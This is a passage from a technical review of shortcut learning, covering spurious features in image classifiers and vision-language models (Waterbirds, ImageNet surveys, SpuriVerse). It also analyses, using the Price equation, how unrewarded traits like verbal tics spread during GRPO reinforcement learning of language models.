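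More data does not always help, however. Marty and colleagues also consider cues that are hard to learn but predict the label very well in the training set. They tested this on handwritten digits that had a colour and a watermark from a bank of patterns, both of which could carry information about the label. The colour is a simple shortcut, but using the watermarks requires memorising many patterns, so the theory predicts that networks will use them only when N is large. The networks' choice of features followed the predicted order. There can be a range of data sizes, between the point where a network stops relying on colour and the point where it starts using watermarks, in which it uses the digit's shape and neither spurious cue.

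### An evolutionary game between training examples

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models training as a game in which the training examples are the players. In evolutionary game theory, strategies with higher payoffs become more common. An example's strategy is the part of the network that its gradient mainly trains, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss at that training step. The model assumes that the network contains one subnetwork for the core feature and another for the shortcut, and that both exist early in training.

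The payoffs depend on how much each subnetwork has already learned and on an overlap γ, which measures how far an example that trains one subnetwork also affects the other. In one of their simulations, the core subnetwork starts with a training intensity of 0.02 and the shortcut subnetwork with 0.4, since networks usually learn the shortcut first. With an overlap of, say, 0.5, the payoffs are:

| Strategy of the example | Payoff if the update trains the core subnetwork | Payoff if it trains the shortcut subnetwork |
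|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Each strategy is stable once every example follows it. The core strategy then yields twice as much as the shortcut strategy, because the shortcut subnetwork has already made most of its easy gains. But an example that follows the core strategy while the rest follow the shortcut does worse than they do, and the core strategy does better on average only if more than 57% of the examples already follow it.

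Each example also has a small chance of switching strategy at random. When the network computes its gradient from all the examples at once (full-batch training), moving from all-shortcut to all-core requires 57% of the examples to switch, while moving back requires only 43%. As the switching rate goes to zero, the system spends nearly all its time in the all-shortcut state.

With small random batches, an example's payoff depends on the other examples in its batch. If one batch contains only core followers, each has a payoff of 1.18, while shortcut followers in other batches have 0.59, so the core strategy spreads. Starting this spread takes only as many switches to the core strategy as there are examples in a batch, however large the training set is. Li and colleagues prove that if the training set is large enough and the core strategy has the higher payoff, small-batch training ends up with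 every example following the core strategy.

This result applies to unlimited training time and vanishing switching rates. A batch of 128 examples that all follow a rare strategy is extremely unlikely, so the theorem does not imply that the change happens within a normal training run. Li and colleagues note that once a network has learned a lot of the shortcut, unlearning it may be very hard.

Their experiment on coloured digits gives modest support. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in both the training and test data. After small-batch training, the gradients of individual examples grouped by digit, and after full-batch training they grouped by colour. Test accuracy was 98.06% with small batches and 97.10% with full batches, but these figures hardly measure reliance on colour, because colour predicted the label equally well in the test data. In a separate comparison, smaller batches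 reduced the team's measure of shortcut bias.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trained on batches, and it kept the shortcut. The results do not conflict, because the assumptions differ. Li and colleagues use squared error and start with a core subnetwork already in place, while LaBonte and Muthukumar use cross-entropy and require the network to learn its core feature from scratch. Their theorem also covers only shortcuts with almost no exceptions. Together, the results suggest that small batches may help a network use a core feature it has already begun to learn, but will not reliably create one.

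The game has selection and mutation but no counterpart to linkage. The shortcut strategy spreads because it lowers the loss of the examples that use it, not because it is linked to another strategy that lowers their loss.

### What happens when the shortcut is removed

For a trained model, the test for a hitchhiker means setting the spurious weight to zero, leaving the other weights as they are, and measuring the training loss again. A second measurement uses new data in which the spurious feature has nothing to do with the label. The regression examples give these results:

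| Case | Core and spurious weights | Training loss | Training loss without the spurious feature | Loss on new data with the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.9, at the spurious weight's peak | 0.55 and 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Correlation 1, after training | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Noise on both features, after training | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Removing the spurious feature raises the training loss in every case, so the feature is a proxy and not a hitchhiker. On the new data, the loss without the feature is the same as in the fourth column, because only the core feature is left. Removing the spurious feature therefore lowers the loss on the new data, from 0.18 to 0.10 in the first case.

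The result holds even while gradient descent is reducing the spurious weight. At t = 10 in the first case, the spurious weight is 0.184, and the value that minimizes the loss, given the core weight at that time, is 0.165. Reducing the spurious weight slightly therefore lowers the loss, but removing the feature makes the loss about five times as large.

Removing the shortcut from Puli and colleagues' classifier would likewise raise the loss on about 900 of the 1,000 training examples, because the shortcut increases their margins. These include some of the examples with the smallest margins, which dominate the loss after long training. Removing the shortcut would lower the loss on the other 100.

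The test result changes if the model can retrain after the removal. In the first two cases, the core weight then rises to 1 and the training loss returns to zero, so the shortcut was useful to the model with its original weights but not necessary. With noise on both features, the loss settles at 0.167, above the original 0.10. The same distinction arises in genetics when disabling a gene lowers fitness but the population later evolves a way to compensate.

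If a network's hidden layers encode a spurious feature that its output ignores, removing the feature would leave the loss unchanged. By this test, the feature could be a hitchhiker, but it would not be a shortcut, because the network does not rely on it.

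## How often trained networks rely on spurious features

A network has learned a shortcut only if its output depends on the spurious feature, but many experiments measure something weaker. Some show only that the feature correlates with the right answer in the data. Others show only that the network represents the feature, meaning that a researcher can decode it from the hidden layers.

### Present, represented, relied upon

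*MMGist* (2026) reports a test in which five models, including GPT-5-Mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered benchmark questions about images without seeing the images. The models did best on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, answering 66.7% correctly. Sometimes the wording gave the answer away, and sometimes general knowledge was enough. A model could therefore do well on AI2D without using the diagrams, but the test does not show whether these models ignore the diagrams when they have them.

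Researchers often study what a network represents by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activity of the network's hidden layers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in controlled tests with synthetic data that probes could recover a property with high accuracy even when the network's task did not require it.

To test whether a network relies on a feature, researchers change the feature and observe the output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises how Elazar and colleagues did this for language models in 2021. They removed the directions in the hidden layers that carried a given property and measured how the model's behaviour changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any removal might do some damage. How well a probe could read a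 property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

Researchers can also change the input. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained a network to tell whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, with 90.79% accuracy. When the team replaced the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The network relied mostly on the eyes, perhaps because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too. The network was fully connected, a simple type that engineers seldom use for images today.

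### Waterbirds

The best-known benchmark for this kind of reliance is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background, which gives four groups of very different sizes:

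| Group | Training images | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The training set has 4,795 images. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. In those two sets, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that there are enough images of the unusual combinations to measure accuracy on them.

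A classifier that looked only at the background would get 95% of the training images right but every image in the two small groups wrong. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of reliance on the background, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst.

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, that had already been trained on other images and trained it further on Waterbirds. It classified every training image correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Misclassifying 40% of the waterbirds on land lowers this average by less than half a percentage point.

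The results were much worse when the team stopped training early or used a very strong penalty on large weights, as the regression examples in the previous section would suggest. Early stopping gave 93.8% average accuracy but only 6.7% worst-group accuracy. The strong penalty gave 95.7% average accuracy and 21.3% worst-group accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap in unaltered photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men. A network trained to recognise blond hair was right 94.8% of the time on average but 41.1% in its worst group.

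### A network that recognises the bird and still gets it wrong

A worst-group accuracy of 60% might mean that the network never learned what waterbirds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by putting the birds on a plain grey background. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees:

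| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy with land and water backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

All three networks had learned to recognise the birds about equally well, but the second and third made more mistakes because they also used the background. A network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone, so a strong background score could outweigh the bird's score.

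These networks had been pretrained on a large set of other photographs and may have already learned much about birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in networks without pretraining. They joined pictures of digits and vehicles, as Shah and colleagues had done, and trained networks on data in which the digit always or almost always matched the vehicle. When 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern, a simple classifier using the network's last hidden layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. The vehicle was much harder to identify from that layer when the pattern had no exceptions.

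A network can represent both the core feature and the spurious one, while its final layer gives too much weight to the spurious one. Retraining only that layer can correct much of this.

### Hospital markings in chest X-rays

In 2018 Zech and colleagues reported on a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. According to *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), the network had learned to identify which hospital system a scan came from with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token that appeared only on that hospital's scans. The hospital helps predict pneumonia if the disease is more common in one hospital's scans than in another's. The network did poorly on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

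The network's ability to identify hospitals shows only that it represented where a scan came from. Its poor results at other hospitals suggest that it also relied on this information, although differences in patients and equipment may have contributed. As with the bird feeder and the hummingbird, a test on new scans from the original hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

### Counting spurious features in ImageNet

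Waterbirds has one spurious feature, which its designers put there. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi examined how common such features are in ordinary data, using ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of 232 classes, they took the five features, or units in a network's last hidden layer, that contributed most to recognising it. They showed paid workers the pictures that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and the workers judged whether those regions belonged to the object, a separate object or the background. By these judgements, 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and feature, or about 14%, were spurious.

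Singla, Moayeri and Feizi then extended the survey to all 1,000 classes, with five features for each. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 (12.6%) were spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. One feature that responded to mountains was spurious for the Alpine ibex, the marmot and the ski, but legitimate for the classes "volcano" and "valley".

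In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Yannic Neuhaus and his colleagues used a stricter standard, calling a spurious feature harmful only if it could make the network predict the class without the object in the picture. They examined ten combinations of units for each class, about 10,000 in total, and generated a picture that strongly activated each one. A reviewer marked a combination as spurious if this picture and the most relevant training photographs mainly showed something other than the object. A second reviewer then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 features in 233 classes, or about 3% of the combinations.

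The two percentages are not directly comparable because the surveys used different networks and examined different numbers of features per class. Neuhaus and colleagues also doubt that the features in the earlier survey are harmful. They point out that adding noise to the supposedly spurious regions and adding it to the core regions did not have significantly different effects on accuracy.

Neither survey could find every spurious feature. Singla and Feizi's method may miss features that aren't in a particular part of the picture, such as a person's gender. The number of features also doesn't measure how many pictures a network gets wrong because of them. About 30% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures show at least part of a bird feeder, and relying on the feeder does no harm in those.

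The number of networks with shortcuts also depends on how a shortcut is defined. Li and colleagues count a feature as a shortcut if the model's mistaken reliance on it is greater than on the core feature. They prove that every classifier with accuracy between 0% and 100% has at least one. By that standard practically every real network has a shortcut, so it is more useful to measure how much a network's output depends on one.

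### Benchmarks that may exaggerate the problem

Some researchers think that certain well-known results reflect the tests more than the networks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, measured how much the spurious feature matters in a range of benchmarks. They trained one network normally and another with extra weight on the small groups. Their measure, K, is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two networks assign to the worst group's labels. A high K means that the spurious correlation makes the task harder.

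K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. It was close to zero for ImageNetBG, a benchmark about backgrounds, where normal training gave almost the same accuracy in every group. It was slightly negative for MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Words like "never" correlate with contradiction in MultiNLI, and Sagawa and colleagues had found 82.5% accuracy on average but 65.7% in the worst group. If extra weight on the small groups does not help, some groups may contain harder examples, so low worst-group accuracy alone is weak evidence of a shortcut.

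The rankings of corrective methods also differed between benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. But K was 1.35 for CheXpert, a set of real chest X-rays, about the same as for Waterbirds, so benchmark design does not explain every case.

A second dispute concerns texture. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks tended to classify these pictures by texture, while people tended to use shape, and many researchers concluded that convolutional networks rely on texture by nature.

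Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, think the test favoured that result. The texture covered the background as well as the object and carried some colour and local shape. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they weakened texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each image into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%, so the first network's heavy reliance on local shape came largely from its training.

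These comparisons probably understate the role of texture. When the team measured 800 pictures, a texture filter nearly identical to the one used in the comparisons left about half of the texture, while shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. The experiment suggests that texture matters less than many researchers believed, but it doesn't show how a network would perform without any texture.

### Vision-language models

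Most of the older evidence concerns classifiers trained on a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models learn from much more varied images and text and can answer open questions about an image. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) write in *SpurLens* that Waterbirds and CelebA do not challenge such models when they have not been trained on those datasets. This does not show that the models avoid shortcuts in general, because they never trained on the unbalanced mixtures of images that teach a classifier to use the background.

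Hosseini and colleagues looked for shortcuts the models might have learned elsewhere by asking GPT-4 to suggest up to 32 cues that often appear with an object. An automatic detector sorted photographs of the object by how strongly each cue was present. They compared a model's accuracy on photographs with and without each cue, and reported the cue with the largest gap for each object.

On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the cue and 67.6% without it. When the object was missing, the model falsely reported it 26 times as often if the cue was there. Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Hosseini and colleagues found large gaps in all five models they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B, a 2026 model.

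These figures are worst cases, because the researchers picked the most damaging cue for each object. They also compared different photographs, and hydrants in warehouses may be harder to see for other reasons, so the evidence is weaker than that from replacing the eyes in a portrait. The researchers say that their figures can't be used to rank the models.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases, or 1.7% of all the errors. The true share may be higher, since the reviewers saw only the errors GPT-4o had flagged. One of the cues is an open umbrella, which leads a model to say it is raining when the sun is visibly shining.

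For each case, the team generated new images with and without the cue. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. They then tested 15 models on the original questions, on the generated images that contained the cue, and on ordinary questions from the same sources:

| Model | Original questions with a misleading cue | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
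|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 38% | 43% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31% | 38% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34% | 43% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22% | 23% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 47% | 83% |
| o4-mini | 33% | 51% | 82% |
| o3 | 29% | 50% | 85% |
| Random guessing | 41% | 41% | 41% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original questions, so the cues steered them towards particular wrong answers. The team chose the questions from GPT-4o's mistakes, so its score is low by design. Telling GPT-4o to watch for misleading features raised its score on these questions from 16% to 42%, about the level of guessing.

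Misleading cues seem to cause only a small share of models' mistakes on ordinary questions, but when such a cue is present, the models are wrong more than half the time. Someone who knows which cues a model relies on could make it fail far more often than it does on benchmarks.

### The effect of scale and more varied data

The two Llama models belong to the same family, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of size alone. The 90-billion-parameter model did better than the 11-billion-parameter model on ordinary questions but worse on both kinds of question with a misleading cue. The larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one on the original questions and no better on the generated images. With only 124 cases, differences of a few points could easily be chance. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4o-mini on the generated images, but OpenAI has not published their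 sizes. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison leaves out the largest current ones.

Neuhaus and colleagues found that more varied training data helped. For each of 100 spurious features, they collected 75 photographs showing the feature without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. Their score is roughly the probability that a model is more confident the object is present in a real picture of the object than in one of these photographs. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart scores 0.5.

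A vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 0.850 after training on the 1,000 ImageNet classes alone. It scored 0.917 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more classes. The same earlier training raised a large convolutional network's score from 0.803 to 0.910. Bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes in ImageNet-21k, so training on it rewards the network for telling a feeder from a hummingbird. Some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bookshop", remained strongly affected by spurious features.

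Models trained on LAION-2B, a much larger collection of captioned pictures without such labels, did no better than those trained on ImageNet-21k. This suggests that labels that separate an object from the things that usually appear with it matter more than the number of pictures. The scores come from hard cases, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had mistaken for the object.

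Singla, Moayeri and Feizi compared 42 pretrained models by adding noise to different parts of the pictures. Vision transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, and transformers trained with CLIP, a method that matches pictures to captions, were highly susceptible to them when used without further training. Models with the same accuracy on normal pictures could differ greatly in accuracy once noise covered everything but the object.

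## How reinforcement learning spreads traits that earn no reward

The shortcuts in the last two sections lowered the training loss, so they are proxies, not hitchhikers. Reinforcement learning is a better place to look for hitchhikers because it usually rewards a whole output. If a language model solves a problem but also pads its answer with a stock phrase, training makes the whole answer more likely, including the phrase.

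### One reward for a whole completion

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far, and samples one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for tasks such as maths problems, in which a program checks the final answer and gives the complete sequence a reward of 1 or 0, with no reward for intermediate steps.

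A policy gradient turns that single number into an update of all the parameters. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version, the model writes a group of G completions for the same prompt, and each one's reward Rᵢ is compared with the group's average R̄:

θ ← θ + η (1/G) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ).

Here aᵢₜ is token t of completion i, and π(aᵢₜ) is the probability the model gave that token when generating it. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(aᵢₜ) makes the token more likely. In practice, GRPO adds a few refinements, such as a limit on the size of each update.

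If two of eight completions are correct, the mean reward R̄ is 0.25, so every token in a correct completion gets a weight of +0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that the weight never depends on a token's position. If a completion succeeds because of one good step in the middle, the update gives the preamble and filler the same weight as that step.

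Other methods divide the credit more finely than GRPO. In PPO, an older algorithm, a second network called a critic estimates the expected reward at each point in the text, so each token gets its own weight. Process reward models score each step of the reasoning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of these methods, puts GRPO's credit among the coarsest. According to *OPPO* (2026), the ideal credit for a token is the change it makes in expected reward.

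It is tempting to blame coarse credit for the spread of useless traits. A small example shows that this is mostly wrong.

### A verbal tic that nobody rewards

Suppose a model first picks a good or a bad method, each half the time, and then either adds a verbal tic, such as "and there we have it", or doesn't. It adds the tic 40% of the time after the good method and 10% of the time after the bad one. The reward is 1 for the good method and 0 for the bad one, whether or not the model adds the tic.

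The simplest form of training multiplies each kind of completion's share by its reward and divides by the average reward, which is 0.5:

| Completion | Share at the start | Reward | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good method, tic | 20% | 1 | 40% |
| Good method, no tic | 30% | 1 | 60% |
| Bad method, tic | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| Bad method, no tic | 45% | 0 | 0% |

The tic rises from 25% to 40%. The Price equation gives the same answer. Relative fitness is 2 for the good method and 0 for the bad one, so its covariance with the tic is 2 × 0.20 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is exactly the rise. After that, every completion earns the same reward, so the covariance is zero and the tic stays at 40%.

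A policy gradient reaches the same result in many small steps instead of one. If p is the share of completions that use the good method, the share with the tic is 0.1 + 0.3p. As p rises from 50% to 100%, the share with the tic rises from 25% to 40%, and the covariances of the small steps add up to this increase of 0.15.

This tic is a hitchhiker in the strict sense. If someone deleted it from every completion, the rewards would be exactly the same.

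### Why the later choice gets no push of its own

The credit that GRPO gives the tic's tokens when the good method succeeds does not explain why the tic spreads, because on average it does not make the tic more likely after the good method. The tic's log-odds after the good method is the adjustable number that sets its probability there, which is 40%. Completions with the good method have a reward 0.5 above average. The 40% of them that contain the tic each push its log-odds up by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the 60% without it each push the log-odds down by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The average push is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.

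The same cancellation happens after the bad method, so the tic's rate after each method doesn't change on average. The tic becomes more common only because the good method does.

The same rule holds for policy gradients in general. OpenAI's tutorial chapter *Part 3* explains that an action should get credit only for rewards that come after it, because the terms for earlier rewards average out to zero. OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves that they do. In the example, the checker gives the reward at the end, but the method determines that reward before the tic appears, so the terms for the tic also average out to zero.

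Perfect credit assignment would therefore not stop the tic from spreading. By the standard in *OPPO*, a tic that follows the good method deserves no credit, because the expected reward is 1 both before and after it. A training method that followed this standard would leave the tic's log-odds unchanged in every completion, whereas GRPO leaves them unchanged only on average. In both cases, the tic ends up in 40% of completions.

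Coarse credit adds noise, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) traces the high variance of the earliest such methods to it. In a group of eight completions, four of them with the good method, the push on the tic's log-odds averages zero but is typically about 0.06 in size, while the push on the good method's log-odds is a steady 0.25. Over many updates the steady pushes add up and the random ones partly cancel, though the random ones can still move the tic's rate somewhat in either direction, much as genetic drift moves a neutral allele.

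Unlike genetic drift, this wandering stops once all completions for a prompt earn the same reward. Every weight Rᵢ − R̄ is then zero and, as Mishra and colleagues note, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The tic stays at whatever rate it has reached.

Training with random rewards isolates the effect of noise. When the reward is unrelated to the output, a plain policy gradient doesn't push any trait up or down on average. Yet Clay and colleagues report that training with random rewards on a broad range of prompts makes a model's output more varied and its abilities worse. On a narrow range of prompts, it can improve performance if the model already gives the right answers a high probability.

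The calculation also assumes that separate parameters control the method and the tic. In a real network, the same parameters affect both, which is closer to pleiotropy than to linkage. An update that favours the good method may therefore also change how often the tic follows it.

### A tic that comes first

The result changes if the tic comes before the method. With the same shares of the four kinds of completion, the model now opens with the tic 25% of the time. It uses the good method 80% of the time after the tic (0.20 out of 0.25) and 40% of the time without it (0.30 out of 0.75).

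Opening with the tic raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.8, so the policy gradient directly raises the tic's probability. The expected gradient on the tic's log-odds is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.075. This gradient shrinks as the model learns to pick the good method with or without the tic.

Whether this tic is a hitchhiker depends on what changing it alone would do. A language model chooses each token only from the prompt and the text so far. If an experimenter typed the tic at the start of every answer, the model would therefore pick the good method 80% of the time, just as it does when it writes the tic itself. An opening phrase that predicts success for a given prompt also causes that success, so it is a proxy rather than a hitchhiker. A phrase like "let me check this carefully" could work this way if it leads the model to check.

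A tic at the end of an answer can't do this, so whether a trait can hitchhike depends partly on where it appears in the completion.

### When the tic costs reward

Now put the tic back after the method and let it cost 0.2, so that the good method earns 1 without it and 0.8 with it. The bad method still earns nothing. The average reward is 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.46, and the covariance between reward and tic is

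0.8 × 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.46 = +0.045.

Dividing by the average reward gives a rise of about 0.098, so one round of reweighting increases the share of completions with the tic from 25% to 34.8%, even though the tic lowers the reward of every successful completion that contains it.

The rise is temporary, because the tic spreads only while some completions are still bad and the tic is rarer in them. If the model always used the good method and added the tic 40% of the time, the covariance would be 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.92 = −0.048. After one round, the tic would be in 34.8% of completions and the covariance would be −0.045. Each further round would multiply the odds of the tic by 0.8, so after ten more rounds it would be in about 5% of completions.

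A policy gradient pushes the tic's log-odds after the good method down from the first update (−0.024). The tic's overall share still rises at first, because the good method becomes more common and this adds more tics than the push removes.

A harmful allele does not decline in this way if recombination never separates it from a neighbouring favoured allele whose benefit is larger than the harm, because no chromosome carries the favoured allele alone. The model, by contrast, already produces good completions without the tic, and whether the tic appears is sampled anew in each completion.

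If a model always added the tic after the good method, training would have no completions with the method alone to reinforce, and the tic would stay even though it lowers the reward. Experiments by Clay and colleagues show how hard it is for a model to learn something it almost never does. They trained models to produce a line from a film, rewarding only the exact line. A model that produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start learned to do so reliably, after about 40 updates with no visible progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Models can learn such rare behaviour if the reward gives credit for getting closer, but a checker that only marks answers right or wrong gives no partial credit.

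### The Price equation for a language model

Soubki and colleagues treat every possible pair of a prompt and a completion as a member of a population. Each update multiplies a pair's probability by a factor ω, which is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. A scoring function s measures how much of a trait a pair has, for instance 1 if the completion contains the tic and 0 if not. If T is the average score, the steps that give the Price equation in biology give

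ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs).

The factor ω takes the place of relative fitness. It averages 1 as long as no update gives probability to a pair that had none before.

The second term, transmission, is zero for any trait of the text, since a completion with the tic has it regardless of which version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits inside the model, such as how strongly an internal feature responds to a text. An update can change the response to the same text, making Δs nonzero.

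They call a hitchhiker positive if the average covariance over the training run is above zero, and negative if it is below zero.

To estimate the covariance, they sample completions from the model before an update and compute the probability of each one under the updated model, which gives ω for each completion. They then measure the change in the trait directly, using fresh completions from both versions, and compare it with the estimate.

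Close agreement between the estimate and the measurement is evidence that the sampling was adequate, but it can't show why a trait spread. The equation is true by definition, so with unlimited samples the two would match perfectly for every trait in every training run. A mismatch would suggest too few samples or an error in the code.

The covariance Cov(ω, s) doesn't show whether a trait spread along with a rewarded method or became more likely within that method. In the original two-choice example, the good method takes over and the tic's rate rises from 25% to 40%. A different update could leave the model picking each method half the time but raise the tic's rate after the good method from 40% to 70%. The tic's overall rate would again rise from 25% to 40%, and Cov(ω, s) would again be 0.15. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing completions that use the same method. Among those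 with the good method, the tic's rate stays at 40% in the first case and rises to 70% in the second.

Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism, which assigns a change that has already happened to selection or transmission, and they don't claim to predict training. The equation can't forecast the change because computing ω requires the updated model. A forecast would need an extra rule for how the model and the trait develop from one update to the next. In the two-choice example, that rule is an assumption that the tic's rate after each method stays fixed, but nobody knows of a rule that works for a full language model.

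### A simulated policy

The first experiment simulates 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, without a language model. The policy is a table of 8,192 adjustable numbers, one for each prompt-answer pair. All answers to a prompt start out equally likely. Each pair has a hidden quality drawn at random, and a higher quality makes a reward of 1 more likely. Each pair also either has a trait or lacks it. Two settings control how common the trait is at the start and how it correlates with quality. The correlation can be positive, zero or negative.

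By design, the trait never affects the reward, so it is strictly a hitchhiker. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, it became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The reward changed in the same way in every setting, so someone watching only the reward could not have noticed the difference.

In the table, the covariance formula matches the trait's change exactly because the program can add up all 8,192 pairs. The team also estimated the formula from samples. With at least 64 samples per update, the estimated total change was within 0.0052 of the true one. With fewer samples, the error reached 0.024.

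The simulation is more like an asexual population than a language model, because its policy can only choose between complete answers, each with fixed traits. The policy can drop the trait and still give an equally good answer only if the table contains one without it. A language model builds each answer from many separate choices. The simulation therefore shows that a useless trait can spread under GRPO, but not how often this happens in a model that can make those choices separately.

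### Features inside a model

In the second experiment, the team tracked features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a language model with about two billion parameters, while it trained on arithmetic word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down one layer's activity into many features, in this case 32,768, with only 100 active for each token. A completion's score for a feature was that feature's highest activity at any token.

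The team chose 15 features before training. Five had the strongest positive correlations with a correct answer (about 0.25 to 0.27), five had the strongest negative ones (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five controls had almost no correlation. Training lasted 20 updates, each using eight completions for each of 32 problems, and the team repeated the run three times.

They excluded transmission by training only the layers after the one they measured. A given text therefore always produced the same activity in the measured layer, so any change in a feature's average had to come from a change in what the model wrote.

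For the ten non-control features, the estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98, and the line relating them had a slope of 1.02. Because the equation is an identity, these figures mainly show that 512 completions per update were enough for a good estimate. Leaving out the first three updates, when the features changed most, lowered the correlation only to 0.97.

During training, features that initially had a positive correlation with reward generally became more active and those with a negative correlation became less active, while the controls mostly stayed near their initial levels. The equation doesn't guarantee this, since it involves ω and not the reward. The initial correlation roughly predicted whether a feature would become more or less active, but not by how much.

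The features also stopped changing after about three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems continued to rise, from about 16% to 63% over the whole run. One possible reason is that the program checks only the last answer in the text, so a model that solves the problem and then invents and answers another usually gets no reward. Learning to stop after the first answer could produce quick early gains and change several features at once. This is a guess, because the team did not try to find out what the features represent.

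They also did not switch any feature off to see whether accuracy fell. Some features may help the model solve the problems, and others may only be active in texts that happen to be correct. The data do not show which are proxies and which are hitchhikers.

### When the update changes the features themselves

In another run, the team trained all 24 layers, so the same text could produce different activity before and after an update. They measured the model after every third update, which gave seven intervals in each run.

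The average size of transmission was 55% of the observed change for the five features with positive initial correlations and 2% for the five with negative ones.

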